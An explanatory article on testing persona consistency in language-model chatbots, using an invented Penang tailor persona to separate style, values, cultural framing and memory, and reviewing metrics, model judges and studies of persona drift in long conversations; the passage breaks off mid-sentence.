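# Persona consistency in language-model dialogue: testing style, values, cultural framing and memory separately

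## What it means for a chatbot to keep its persona

In research on conversational AI, a persona is the person or character that someone has told a language model to be. A persona profile is the written description of that character, and a role-conditioned chatbot is one whose replies follow such a profile. "Persona consistency" loosely means how well the chatbot remains that character from one reply to the next. Researchers have used the term for several things, including avoiding contradictions, keeping a recognisable voice, holding stable values and accurately recalling a life story. A chatbot can do well on one of these and badly on another within the same conversation, so readers cannot tell from a single score for "staying in character" which one has failed.

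Role-conditioned chatbots are used for entertainment, companionship, interactive storytelling and education (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *ArcANE*), and also as characters in games. A Socratic tutor, the example in *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), is of little use if it starts giving out answers halfway through the session. Medical schools, social scientists and product designers use persona agents in place of human participants, where an unstable persona makes the data unreliable. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient who denies any drug allergy and later reports a severe reaction to penicillin. The study put eight groups of persona agents and 63 real people through the same interrogation, and no group of agents matched the people overall.

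### How a prompt produces a character

The profile usually goes into the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's first message. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, recommends setting a role there to focus behaviour and tone, and says that even one sentence makes a difference. Its example is a single line that makes the model a coding assistant specialising in Python. The system prompt doesn't change the model itself, so the same model will play a different persona if a developer gives it a different prompt.

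A model's context window is all the text it can draw on while writing a reply, including the reply itself. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the system prompt, every earlier message and the new output count toward the limit, and each reply becomes part of the input for the next one. Most of the company's current models hold up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. Some chat interfaces also drop the oldest messages first, and developers can have early messages condensed into a summary, so an early remark may later be missing or survive only in paraphrase.

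Luz de Araujo and colleagues write the dependence as a formula:

*r*ₜ = *f*(*p*, *h*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the reply at turn *t*, *f* is the model, *p* is the system message containing the persona, *u*ₜ is the user's latest message, and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the whole dialogue before that message. The profile *p* stays the same length while *h*, which includes the model's own earlier replies, grows. A slip at turn 12 is therefore part of the input at turn 13 and every later turn, unless something removes it. By turn 100, a profile of fifty words may be followed by tens of thousands of words about recipes and train tickets. Luz de Araujo and colleagues observed personas fading even though all their dialogues fitted inside the models' context windows, so lack of room does not explain the fading.

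### Mei Ling, and four ways to lose her

An invented persona makes the separate parts easier to see. Suppose a developer writes this system prompt:

> You are Mei Ling, 68, a retired tailor in Penang. You speak in short, dry sentences. Security and tradition matter more to you than excitement. You will not hold a wedding in the seventh lunar month. Your grandson is allergic to peanuts.

In Chinese custom, the seventh lunar month is Ghost Month, when the dead are believed to wander among the living and many families avoid weddings. In 2027 it runs from 2 to 31 August.

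Four properties of Mei Ling's replies can go right or wrong. *Style* is how she speaks: word choice, sentence length, tone and level of formality. *Values* are what she treats as important, and in what order. *Cultural framing* covers the norms, customs and assumptions through which she interprets a situation. *Memory* is her use of her own past and of what the two speakers have already said. Imagine that the user is her niece, who wants advice about a wedding, a career and a family dinner. Each of these replies loses one property and keeps the rest:

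| Property lost | Reply | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Style | "What a wonderful question! There are so many exciting factors to explore together," followed by three warm paragraphs in favour of the steady job | The advice is as cautious as she is |
| Values | "Quit the bank. Open the surf school. Life is short." | The voice is hers |
| Cultural framing | "Saturday, 14 August 2027. Hall is cheap that week." | Voice, thrift, and the custom itself if the niece asks about it |
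| Memory | "Make satay for the boy. Plenty of peanut sauce." | Voice, and a grandmother's priorities |

The wedding date is the most instructive of these failures. If the niece now asks whether her aunt has any rule about dates, the chatbot may well answer correctly, "Never in the seventh month. Bad luck." The rule is in the context window and the model can retrieve it when asked, but the date it offered a moment earlier breaks that rule. A test consisting only of questions about Mei Ling's customs would miss this failure.

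There is good evidence that models fail in this way, though most of it concerns facts about users rather than personas. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 memory systems on long conversation histories that revealed 1,000 preferences of 50 simulated users. Each preference was tested twice, in separate sessions. One test asked about it directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The other set a task that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it. The best system acted on roughly two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini, with the whole history in its context window, acted on 16.3%. The systems did worst on preferences related to health and therapy.

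*We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Mei Ling's case because its test includes the rules of a fictional world and a character's own principles. In one condition, the researchers gave the relevant memories directly to the model writing the reply, so no retrieval was needed. Even then, only 50.65% of the 310 replies used the memories. Some of the others were probably bland rather than plainly wrong like the August wedding, since a reply of general sympathy counted as a failure. Still, the result makes it hard to blame such failures on retrieval alone.

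Two personas can also differ in voice but hardly at all in substance. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) built a sceptical character and an earnest one on the same model and asked both how to give a friend honest feedback on a weak novel. The voices were unmistakably different, but the advice was nearly the same: find out whether she wants feedback or reassurance, lead with what works, and be specific. The sceptic added a few self-protective conditions, which fits its profile. Brennan and Cheong ran each question once per character and present the comparison as an illustration. It is still a useful warning, because a reader who judged by voice alone would have thought the personas differed much more than they did.

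People who use a companion chatbot draw similar distinctions unprompted. *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 96 people aged 18 to 26 used a chatbot called Auri on a messaging platform, 54 of them for two weeks and 42 for one. Two researchers then coded interviews with 18 of the participants. Seventeen interviewees spoke of Auri recalling earlier facts, preferences and conversations, which the researchers coded as "Memory Continuity". Fourteen spoke of a steady way of talking and a steady temperament, which they coded as a separate theme, "Stable Persona & Tone". The baseline version of Auri could remember facts between sessions but had no emotional state that developed over time. Sixteen interviewees described breaks in continuity when the emotional model was missing, and some of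 these were abrupt changes of mood rather than memory failures. "The shift from sad to happy was jarring," one said. At least 13 of the 18 must have raised both memory and tone, so the interviews show that users notice both, but not whether the two vary independently in the model. None of the study's five themes covers values or customs.

### From contradiction to character

Older research had a narrower target. Chatbots in the 2010s learned from the conversations of thousands of people, so their answers blended many speakers and showed no lasting personality. To address this, *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset called Persona-Chat. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each, such as "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Other crowdworkers, paired at random, each played one of these personas while getting to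 know each other, producing 162,064 utterances. Zhang and colleagues also had the personas rewritten so that a model could not succeed by matching words. For example, "I like basketball" became "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". The sample profiles consist mostly of facts and tastes, such as a diet, a pet or a father's job.

When a profile is made of sentences, a simple test of consistency is whether a reply contradicts any of them. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, treated this as a case of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. They labelled pairs of sentences from Persona-Chat this way, trained a classifier on them, and used it to lower the ranking of contradictory replies among a chatbot's candidates. On a test set about things the speaker has, such as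 pets, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to about 9%. For physical and other attributes, it fell only from 8% to 5.7%.

Welleck and colleagues also drew a distinction that is still needed, between an agent contradicting its own earlier words and contradicting its persona. Agreement with its earlier replies is *self-consistency*, and agreement with its profile is *fidelity*. If Mei Ling claims at turn 3 to be a retired schoolteacher, contrary to her profile, and repeats the claim at turn 30, she is self-consistent but unfaithful to her profile both times. If she mentions two brothers at turn 5 and only a sister at turn 40, she contradicts herself but not her profile, which doesn't mention siblings.

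Their method openly assumes that a contradiction sits within a pair of sentences. Mei Ling's wedding date doesn't fit that assumption. "Saturday, 14 August 2027" conflicts with "no wedding in the seventh lunar month" only if you check a calendar and find that the date falls in that month, so a classifier that looked only at the pair would probably accept the date.

Once large language models could play recognisable characters at length, evaluators began to ask for more than the absence of contradiction. The rubric in *AdaMARP* (2026), a framework for role-play with several agents, groups speaking style, identity, and the stability of motives and values under "character consistency". Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* that a reply can get every detail of the profile right and still not sound or act like the person. Kim and colleagues instead limit "consistency"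 to what an agent asserts, such as its age or occupation, which they score in three ways. They leave out style and values, arguing that tone varies with the occasion and real people hold preferences that seem to conflict, so neither amounts to a contradiction.

That argument is sound for contradiction, but it is weaker where a profile ranks values explicitly. Mei Ling's profile puts security above excitement, so the line "Quit the bank. Open the surf school" departs from it, even though it contradicts nothing she has asserted. For style, values and cultural framing, the useful standard is therefore fidelity to what the developer wrote down.

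### Drift, and change with a reason

*Persona drift* is movement away from the persona as a conversation goes on, but a good performance requires some change. Brennan and Cheong point out that a warm character should answer a grieving user differently from one who is planning a trip, and they count this as adaptation. Characters in stories also change permanently. Song and colleagues ask Harry Potter, at several stages of his story, how he would respond if a former bully got in touch after ten years and asked for help. The early Harry refuses, a later one hesitates, and the last agrees. Each answer is right for its stage, so a test with a single answer key would mark most of them wrong.

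The same applies to Mei Ling. Suppose the niece explains that the groom's father is dying and may not live to September. Mei Ling grumbles, asks at the temple, and agrees to a quiet signing at the registry in August. Her position has changed, and a reader can identify the turn where it changed and the reason. If she instead offers 14 August after forty turns about hems and noodle recipes, with nothing in the conversation to account for the change, her persona has drifted. Auri's users seem to have noticed this difference. They disliked abrupt changes with no visible cause, but some welcomed regret or hesitation as a sign that the character was developing. Test designers have to decide in advance which events would justify which changes, because someone reading a long enough transcript afterwards can find an excuse for almost any change.

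### Judges and baselines

Long conversations yield far more replies than people can grade, so most studies use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's replies. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared their judge with one author's ratings of 250 items and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Li and colleagues found that judges that give one overall mark tend to overrate fluent replies that are out of character. In their tests, GPT-5.4 scored 97% on a strict accuracy measure when the mismatched profile was the exact opposite of the right one, but 44.6% on a harder set with subtler mismatches and two wrong candidates instead of one.

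The *no-persona baseline* is the same model run on the same test without a persona profile, so *p* in the formula above is empty. Comparing scores with and without the profile shows how much the profile contributes. Many chatbots would tell a nervous niece to keep her job at the bank even without Mei Ling's profile in the prompt, so that advice alone is weak evidence that Mei Ling's values influenced the answer.

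## Turning a persona into claims that can be checked

"Is this still Mei Ling?" is too vague to score reliably, so a tester does better to split the profile into single statements and ask about each one. Peng and Shang (2024), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, want each statement to contain only one fact about the character. A reply has to follow from each statement that is relevant to the user's question, and only has to avoid contradicting the others.

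Mei Ling's profile has five sentences and yields ten claims. She is 68, she is retired, she was a tailor, and she lives in Penang. Her sentences are short and her tone is dry. She puts security above excitement, and tradition above excitement. She will not hold a wedding in the seventh lunar month, and her grandson is allergic to peanuts. Splitting the profile also shows that it doesn't rank security against tradition. If the niece asks whether to spend her savings on a full traditional banquet, Mei Ling can answer either way and stay in character.

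Six of the ten claims are enough to show the method:

| Claim | Property | Keeps it | Breaks it | Does not touch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her sentences are short | Style | Sentences average ten words or fewer | A longer average | Never happens, since every reply has sentences |
| Security matters more than excitement | Values | "Keep the bank job until the shop pays." | "Quit the bank. Open the surf school." | A noodle recipe |
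| Tradition matters more than excitement | Values | "Tea ceremony first. Fireworks if there is money left." | "Skip the tea ceremony. Go skydiving." | Directions to the station |
| No wedding in the seventh lunar month | Cultural framing | Offers Saturday, 4 September 2027 | Offers Saturday, 14 August 2027 | Advice about the dress |
| She was a tailor | Memory | "I sewed for a living." | "I taught school." | Advice about trains |
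| Her grandson is allergic to peanuts | Memory | Warns the niece, or suggests satay without the sauce | Suggests peanut sauce for the boy | Dinner for the niece alone |

Style claims apply to every reply, but the others apply only when a relevant situation comes up. Forty turns in which nobody needs a date don't test the wedding rule, so a score for that claim means little unless the tester also reports how many turns tested it.

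Replies that ignore a relevant claim also need careful scoring. If the niece asks what to cook for the boy, only one of the eight claims that aren't about style is relevant. "Ask your mother" ignores the allergy but contradicts nothing, so it satisfies the other seven claims and scores 7 out of 8. Peng and Shang correct for this by subtracting the score of a neutral reply, which here is also 7. "Ask your mother" then gets 0 and a warning about peanuts gets 1. (In practice they add up probabilities from two small classifiers, not yes-or-no verdicts.) Yet their formula also gives 0 to a reply that recommends peanut sauce, because for a relevant claim it checks only whether the reply follows from the claim. A tester should therefore record ignoring an allergy separately from recommending the allergen.

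Long conversations also produce details that the profile doesn't specify, such as how many years Mei Ling sewed. *Synthia* (2025), a method for building personas from people's social media posts, labels each claim about a person as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and counts the last two as hallucinations. That is reasonable for a portrait of a real person. But a model playing a fictional tailor has to invent some of her past, so it makes more sense to accept a new detail the first time it appears and check later statements against it.

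The column that assigns each claim to one property matters because published rubrics sometimes combine several properties in one score. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had their judge rate "style" by how well a reply reflects the character's personality and values in content, tone and manner. A low mark on that scale could mean that Mei Ling has turned chatty, which is a change in style, or that she has told her niece to quit the bank, which is a change in values.

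### Cutting up the reply as well

A long reply can keep a claim in one sentence and break it in the next. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, therefore split the reply and not the profile. They gave models 15 simple personas, each set high, neutral or low on one of five personality traits, and had GPT-4o score every sentence of the output from 1 to 5 on that trait. Two of their measures describe a single reply:

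accuracy = (number of sentences scored in the persona's band) / *n*

internal consistency = 1 − 2*σ* / (max − min)

Here *n* is the number of sentences that could be scored, *σ* is the standard deviation of their scores, and max and min are the ends of the scale. Suppose a persona is neither introverted nor extroverted, and a reply has two sentences scored 5 and two scored 1. The average is a neutral 3, but accuracy is 0 because no sentence is neutral. Internal consistency is also 0 because *σ* is 2.

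Shin and colleagues show the same thing with two short essays about an ordinary day, both written for that persona. One describes coffee, some work and a short walk in an even tone. The other swings between delight in brainstorming with friends and a wish to be left alone. Both are rated neutral when each essay is scored as a whole. When each sentence is scored separately, the even essay gets full marks, while the other gets 0 for accuracy and 0.06 for internal consistency.

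Whole-reply scoring is often good enough for ranking models roughly, since whole-reply accuracy and sentence accuracy correlated at 0.91. They differed mainly on personas set low on a trait, where some replies matched the persona on average but contained sentences that contradicted it. Sentence scoring can also mislead, because a sentence's meaning can depend on its neighbours. "Quit the bank, then. Sleep on the beach" is a warning from a dry old woman, but a judge reading one sentence at a time could take both sentences as encouragement. For this kind of reason, Shin and colleagues recommend their sentence scores as a supplement to whole-reply scoring. They tested only personality, so their results are not direct evidence about customs or memory.

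### What to compare a reply with

A tester can compare a persona's reply with a claim from its profile or with the model's earlier replies. The tester can also ask the persona questions during the dialogue and compare its answers with the profile. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a score for each of these three comparisons. Let *p* be the profile, *r*ₜ the persona's reply at turn *t*, and *T* the number of replies. *J* is a model judge's verdict on two pieces of text, 1 if they are consistent and 0 if not.

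Prompt-to-line = (1/*T*) Σₜ₌₁ᵀ *J*(*p*, *r*ₜ)

Line-to-line = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σₜ₌₂ᵀ min { *J*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ) : *i* < *t* }

Q&A = (1/(*TK*)) Σₜ₌₁ᵀ Σₖ₌₁ᴷ *J*(*a*ₖ, *â*ₜ,ₖ)

Prompt-to-line consistency measures a reply's fidelity to the persona prompt, while line-to-line consistency measures its agreement with earlier replies. The line-to-line score is the minimum across all earlier replies, so a conflict with any one of them is enough to fail the new reply. For Q&A consistency, the tester writes *K* questions about the profile with reference answers *a*ₖ. After each turn, the tester compares these with the answers *â*ₜ,ₖ implied by the dialogue so far.

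Suppose Mei Ling gives these four replies:

| Turn | Reply | Fits the profile | Fits every earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I was a schoolteacher. Retired now." | 0 | – |
| 2 | "Keep the bank job. Steady pay." | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | "Thirty years at the blackboard. My knees remember." | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | "The boy cannot eat peanuts. Cook fish." | 1 | 1 |

Prompt-to-line consistency is 2/4, or 0.5, and line-to-line consistency is 3/3, or 1. She has dropped the trade in her profile without contradicting herself. Suppose the fourth reply were instead "I sewed wedding suits all my life." Prompt-to-line would stay at 0.5, because the new reply also fits the profile, but line-to-line would drop to 2/3, because it conflicts with her earlier reply about the blackboard. Returning to the profile after a slip lowers the line-to-line score, so a tester who tracked only that score would prefer the version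 that sticks to the mistake.

To calculate a Q&A score for the original four replies, we can ask two questions after each turn: what was her trade, and what must her grandson not eat? Judging from her replies alone, the trade is wrong after all four turns and the allergy is unknown until the fourth, so one answer in eight matches and the score is 0.125. In their experiments, however, Abdulhai and colleagues let the model see both the profile and the conversation when it answered multiple-choice questions. A model that looked up "tailor" and "peanuts" each time would score 1 on the same dialogue. Their published Q&A scores therefore partly measure whether the model can still read its profile, which it may do well even when its replies don't match that profile.

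### Agreeing with itself while leaving the persona

Abdulhai and colleagues applied the three scores to three small open models in three settings. The model played a student with a preferred way of learning, a patient talking to a therapist, or a person with a detailed life story chatting to a stranger. Dialogues lasted 10, 20, 40 or 60 "turns". A turn seems to be a single line from either speaker, so a 60-turn dialogue would contain about 30 replies from the persona. The judge was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which agreed with human raters on most items.

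| Setting | Model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama-8B | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| Student | Gemma-2B | 0.511 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| Student | Mistral-7B | 0.728 | 0.975 | 0.892 |
| Patient | Llama-8B | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
| Patient | Gemma-2B | 0.665 | 0.984 | 0.854 |
| Patient | Mistral-7B | 0.863 | 0.964 | 0.810 |
| Open conversation | Llama-8B | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
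| Open conversation | Gemma-2B | 0.871 | 0.900 | 0.780 |
| Open conversation | Mistral-7B | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.793 |

In open conversation, Llama-8B almost never contradicted itself, yet nearly four in ten of its lines failed the check against its profile. One sample dialogue shows how this can happen. According to his profile, Ethan grew up in a small Wisconsin town and works on sustainability for a brewery, but in his first reply he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. When his partner asks about his rescues, he describes one, and he keeps up the invented career from there. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that lines that depart from the profile generally agree with one another, so they consider line-to-line consistency less reliable on its own. Repetition can have the same effect. Deborah, a persona from West Virginia, copies her partner's sentence about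 the parks of Duluth, Minnesota, and keeps repeating it.

The 0.619 is an average over the four dialogue lengths and doesn't show drift, because Llama-8B's score in open conversation rose from 0.488 in the shortest dialogues to 0.714 in the longest. The persona was inconsistent from the start. Part of the rise may also be an artefact of the scoring, because the judge saw each line without the conversation around it. It failed Ethan's first two replies but passed the next three, in which he talks about "his" non-profit without naming the false career again, so he scored 0.6. As a patient, Llama-8B did get worse with length, from 0.738 to 0.571.

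The scores also contain some judging errors. The judge was supposed to answer YES when a line contradicted the profile. For one simulated student, it explained that all five lines fitted his way of learning, but ended three explanations with YES. The dialogue scored 0.4, but should have scored 1 by the judge's own reasoning. A few samples can't show how common these errors were, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences in the table.

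Larger models stayed close to their personas in open conversation, but much less so when playing patients. In a sample of 30 open conversations, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.974 on prompt-to-line consistency and Qwen3-32B scored 0.989. As patients, they scored 0.639 and 0.459, with line-to-line scores of about 0.89. Abdulhai and colleagues, who later used prompt-to-line consistency as a training signal, point out that simulated patients tend to be "cured" within a few turns, and that training models to be helpful pushes them toward cheerfulness. If so, playing a depressed patient goes against the model's training, and a larger model will not necessarily do it better.

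### Other tasks, other runs

Conversation length is only one thing that can change while the profile stays the same. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, kept the persona fixed and varied the task. Five open models answered questionnaires, wrote essays, produced social media posts, replied to single questions and held very short conversations, with five runs of each. The personas specified happiness, occupation, personality or political stance. For every trait the researchers measured how scattered the results were, using normalised entropy:

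*H* = −Σₓ *P*(*x*) log *P*(*x*) / log |*X*|

*X* is the set of possible labels, such as happy and sad, and *P*(*x*) is the share of responses that received label *x*. If we ask Mei Ling five times whether her niece should leave the bank, five answers of "stay" give an entropy of 0, and a four-to-one split gives 0.72. An even split over many runs would give 1.

Some traits were much more consistent than others. For Qwen-2.5 32B, whose results Reusens and colleagues treat as representative, entropy was 0.18 for assigned happiness, 0.21 for occupation, 0.25 for personality and 0.41 for politics. Questionnaires, essays and posts gave more consistent results than chat. In chat, the traits the researchers assigned were not significantly more consistent than those they left open, so a persona validated by questionnaire may still be inconsistent when deployed as a chatbot.

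Part of that result arises because Reusens and colleagues count a neutral response as inconsistent, on the grounds that a persona ought to show. A right-wing persona who names her favourite music without mentioning taxes therefore adds to the entropy, though by the table for Mei Ling her answer does not touch the claim. Their chat questions were about jobs, family, music and television, where they note that political views seldom come up. The chat figures therefore mix personas that were expressed inconsistently with personas that had no occasion to be expressed.

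Low entropy doesn't show that a model is faithful to its persona either, because a sad persona who sounds cheerful in all five runs also has an entropy of 0. To catch this, Reusens and colleagues also recorded which way each trait leaned. They found that models without other instructions tend to sound happy, agreeable and conscientious, so a claim that runs against those defaults, such as Mei Ling's dryness, tests a profile better than one that matches them.

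Shin and colleagues scored GPT-4o's replies sentence by sentence. When it played a close-minded person, 79% of sentences were in character if an interviewer asked about the trait directly, but only 26% were in an essay about where to go on a free holiday. The open-minded persona scored above 90% on both. They also compared repeated runs by measuring how far the spread of sentence scores in one run would have to shift to match the spread in another. Steadiness within a reply and steadiness across runs correlated at only 0.44. Mei Ling may therefore be dry throughout one conversation and chatty throughout the next, which a tester would miss with only one transcript. At a minimum, a tester should repeat each conversation and check the important claims in more than one kind of task.

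### What counts as inconsistent

In the table for Mei Ling, a lapse in style or values counts as much as a false fact. Kim and colleagues, who question personas to find contradictions, would not call such a lapse an inconsistency. They argue that real people vary too. They also have no standard for how a character should sound, because they test commercial chatbots whose profiles they cannot see.

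Researchers who build role-playing systems usually include more in persona consistency. The rubric in *AdaMARP* even penalises drift into generic assistant-like language. *OSPD* (2026), a training method for role-play, has a judge give separate marks for stable personality and values, factual coherence, and style, and accepts a dialogue only if all three reach 70. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) allows a character's core values to change suddenly only after a significant plot event. This rule partly answers the objection about real people. It also fills a gap in the scores used by Abdulhai and colleagues, who acknowledge that these may penalise a justified change of mind.

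Personas whose views don't match their type are a harder problem. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because she puts grid stability first. A judge relying on a general idea of climate activists would mark her real opinion as out of character. Models make the same mistake when they play her, and Chu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning often makes it worse by averaging out such quirks. This is a strong argument against letting a judge guess a persona's values from her occupation or age. A written claim about coal in the activist's profile would prevent that mistake.

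A tester using the narrow definition can conclude that an agent's statements are consistent with one another. That may matter most for a simulated patient or survey respondent, whose statements become data, and the test also works on a chatbot whose profile is secret. But passing does not show that the agent has stayed in character. An agent playing a retired 68-year-old from Penang would pass if it always remembered those facts, even if its personality had changed to that of a bubbly thrill-seeker.

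The broad definition can support that conclusion, but only for traits the profile specifies. If the profile doesn't specify tone, a failing mark for style reflects the judge's own idea of old women in Penang. A tester who wrote the profile has little reason to accept the narrow limit, provided that a "break" in values means a reversed choice rather than just tension. Mei Ling can envy her niece over the surf school, and even say so, without breaking her values if she still tells her to keep the job.

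## Setting up a long conversation

Testing Mei Ling's ten claims takes a conversation long enough to strain them. Someone or something has to play her niece, and the two need a topic. The tester also has to decide how long they talk, when to ask the test questions, and what to run for comparison. Published studies have made these choices very differently, which is one reason their findings on drift are hard to compare.

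### Who plays the niece

Early measurements of drift used a second chatbot as the user. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. For example, one prompt might require every reply to be in French and the other might ask for joyful replies. In 200 such conversations with Llama 2 70B, the copy under test followed its own prompt less and less within eight rounds (one message from each side per round) and began to follow its partner's prompt.

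Either the length of the conversation or the partner could have caused this drift. In a control run, Li and colleagues left the partner's system prompt empty and concluded that the partner's instructions had not caused the drift. But the partner was still a chatbot, whose default behavior could still have contributed. Luz de Araujo and colleagues object that experiments of this kind do not separate the effect of length from the effect of two models talking to each other.

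That effect can be large. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), models negotiated as customers and sellers of hotel rooms, cars and supplies. One of them slipped into its partner's role in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the models and the setting, typically after seven or more turns. A customer might start talking like the hotel. A human partner would normally object, but another model often carries on.

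Some of this echoing comes from the way the software labels the transcript. Chat models receive each earlier message with a label, "user" or "assistant", and if two models share one transcript, one of them may receive its own lines under the other's label. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), a framework for generating dialogues between models, relabels the history for each speaker so that its own lines are always marked as its own. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, human annotators found echoing in 82% of sampled conversations that used the ordinary transcript and in none that used the relabelled one. A tester who uses a model as the niece should therefore check the labels before attributing echoing to the persona.

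Correct labels don't make the partner neutral, however. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies tended to end up in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. The paper calls these regions attractors. They appeared even when neither side had a position to defend, and runs with different random seeds ended in similar places.

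Debates between different models brought their endpoints closer together, by an average of 23.6% across 17 pairs. To see which model had moved, Ko and Geiping calculated a pull for each:

pull on A = (*m* − *s*_A) · (*s*_B − *s*_A) / ‖*s*_B − *s*_A‖²

Here *s*_A and *s*_B are the points where A and B end up when each debates itself, and *m* is where A ends up when it debates B. A pull of 0 means A moved no closer to B's usual endpoint, and 1 means it moved the whole way in that direction. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. This measure captures only part of the change, because the models also moved in other directions. Some of the influence was visible in the text. Claude Haiku's partners commented more on the conversation itself, and GPT-4o mini's partners became more flattering.

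The debaters had positions to argue, not personas, so applying this to Mei Ling is an inference. Still, if GPT-4o mini plays the niece and Mei Ling starts paying compliments, the tester can't tell whether she lost her dryness because the conversation was long or because she copied her partner. Newer models have attractors too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026) reports that four models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached a "spiritual bliss" state within the first half of their conversations with themselves. In this state, meditative language gives way to strings of symbols, which a conversation about train tickets wouldn't usually produce.

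Models also behave differently from real people when they play the user. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people in 1,000 real chatbot dialogues. The people wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing a user suited to the task, wrote 2,102 over the same average number of turns. Simulated users also disclosed more about themselves and gave much more positive feedback. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), assistant models in the user's role rarely end a conversation. A simulated niece who writes 300 cheerful words at a time and never objects would therefore be an unrealistic partner for testing the persona of a woman of few words.

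Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided these problems by fixing the user's messages in advance. Every model and persona received the same messages, so no partner could adapt to the persona or influence it in turn. But a script can't react. If Mei Ling asks which hall the niece has in mind, the next scripted message may be about chewing gum. Real users also repeat themselves, and in the human conversations that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) analyses, a third of user messages only repeated information already given. A script is still the better choice for comparing conditions, and a few conversations with real people can then show whether the result holds in unscripted conversation.

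### What they talk about

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001*. They also tested each model without a persona.

The conversations followed two scripts of 102 messages. One was an interview about the character, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The other used requests real people had sent to chatbots, such as "Could I have a recipe for shortbread?" Each model went through both scripts twice, with the messages in a different order, which made 36 long dialogues per model.

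A model judge rated the replies from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, on style, and on avoiding out-of-character remarks such as "as a language model". All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on. In the task dialogues they were significantly below their starting level from turn 7 onward, whereas in the interviews the drop became significant only in the final turns. The task dialogues scored significantly lower than the interviews from turn 14 onward. When one of the researchers rated 50 of the same replies, the judge's ratings matched exactly 64% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. This agreement is close enough for averaging ratings over many dialogues but not for relying on the rating of a single reply.

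The difference makes sense, because someone asking for shortbread wants a usable recipe, and the model has to supply it while still sounding like Gaston. A recipe also gives a character less room to show his personality than a question about his childhood does. That could lower the ratings throughout the task dialogues, but it doesn't explain why they fell over time. A tester who only interviews Mei Ling about her life will probably get a flattering result, so if the deployed chatbot will mostly help with errands, most of the test should consist of errands.

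### How long they talk

Studies measure conversation length in different units. In this report, a turn is a user message together with its reply, which Luz de Araujo and colleagues call a round. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) counts each message as a turn, so the persona speaks only 14 times in a 28-turn conversation. Drift still appeared within those 14 replies. The experiment tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

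Their 102 turns exceed the length of 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot use. The real dialogues Liu and colleagues studied averaged about seven turns, even after they excluded those with fewer than four. Some sessions are much longer. *ContextEcho* (2026) follows coding assistants for up to 9,643 steps. But for a companion or an adviser, the first 20 turns matter more than the last 20 of a hundred, so it makes sense to test more often near the beginning.

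A long test also has to fit inside the context window, as all of these dialogues did. The models' longest dialogues ranged from about 60,000 tokens for the smaller Nemotron to 110,000 for the smaller Qwen, whose window holds 262,000. The larger Nemotron came closest to its limit, using 96,000 of its 131,000 tokens.

The timing also suggests that a lack of room did not cause the decline. If the longest dialogue grew at an even pace, it would have contained only about 7,500 tokens by turn 7, when the decline in task dialogues was already significant. The task dialogues were still worse when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared the two kinds at equal token counts, so the extra text alone does not explain the gap.

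### Where the questions go

Ratings of ordinary replies show only what the script happens to bring up. To find out whether Gaston still has Gaston's personality at turn 50, a tester needs to ask him specific questions at turn 50. Generating a new 50-turn conversation for every question would be very expensive, so Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated each dialogue once, cut it at ten points, and placed the part before each cut in front of the test questions. The cuts come at

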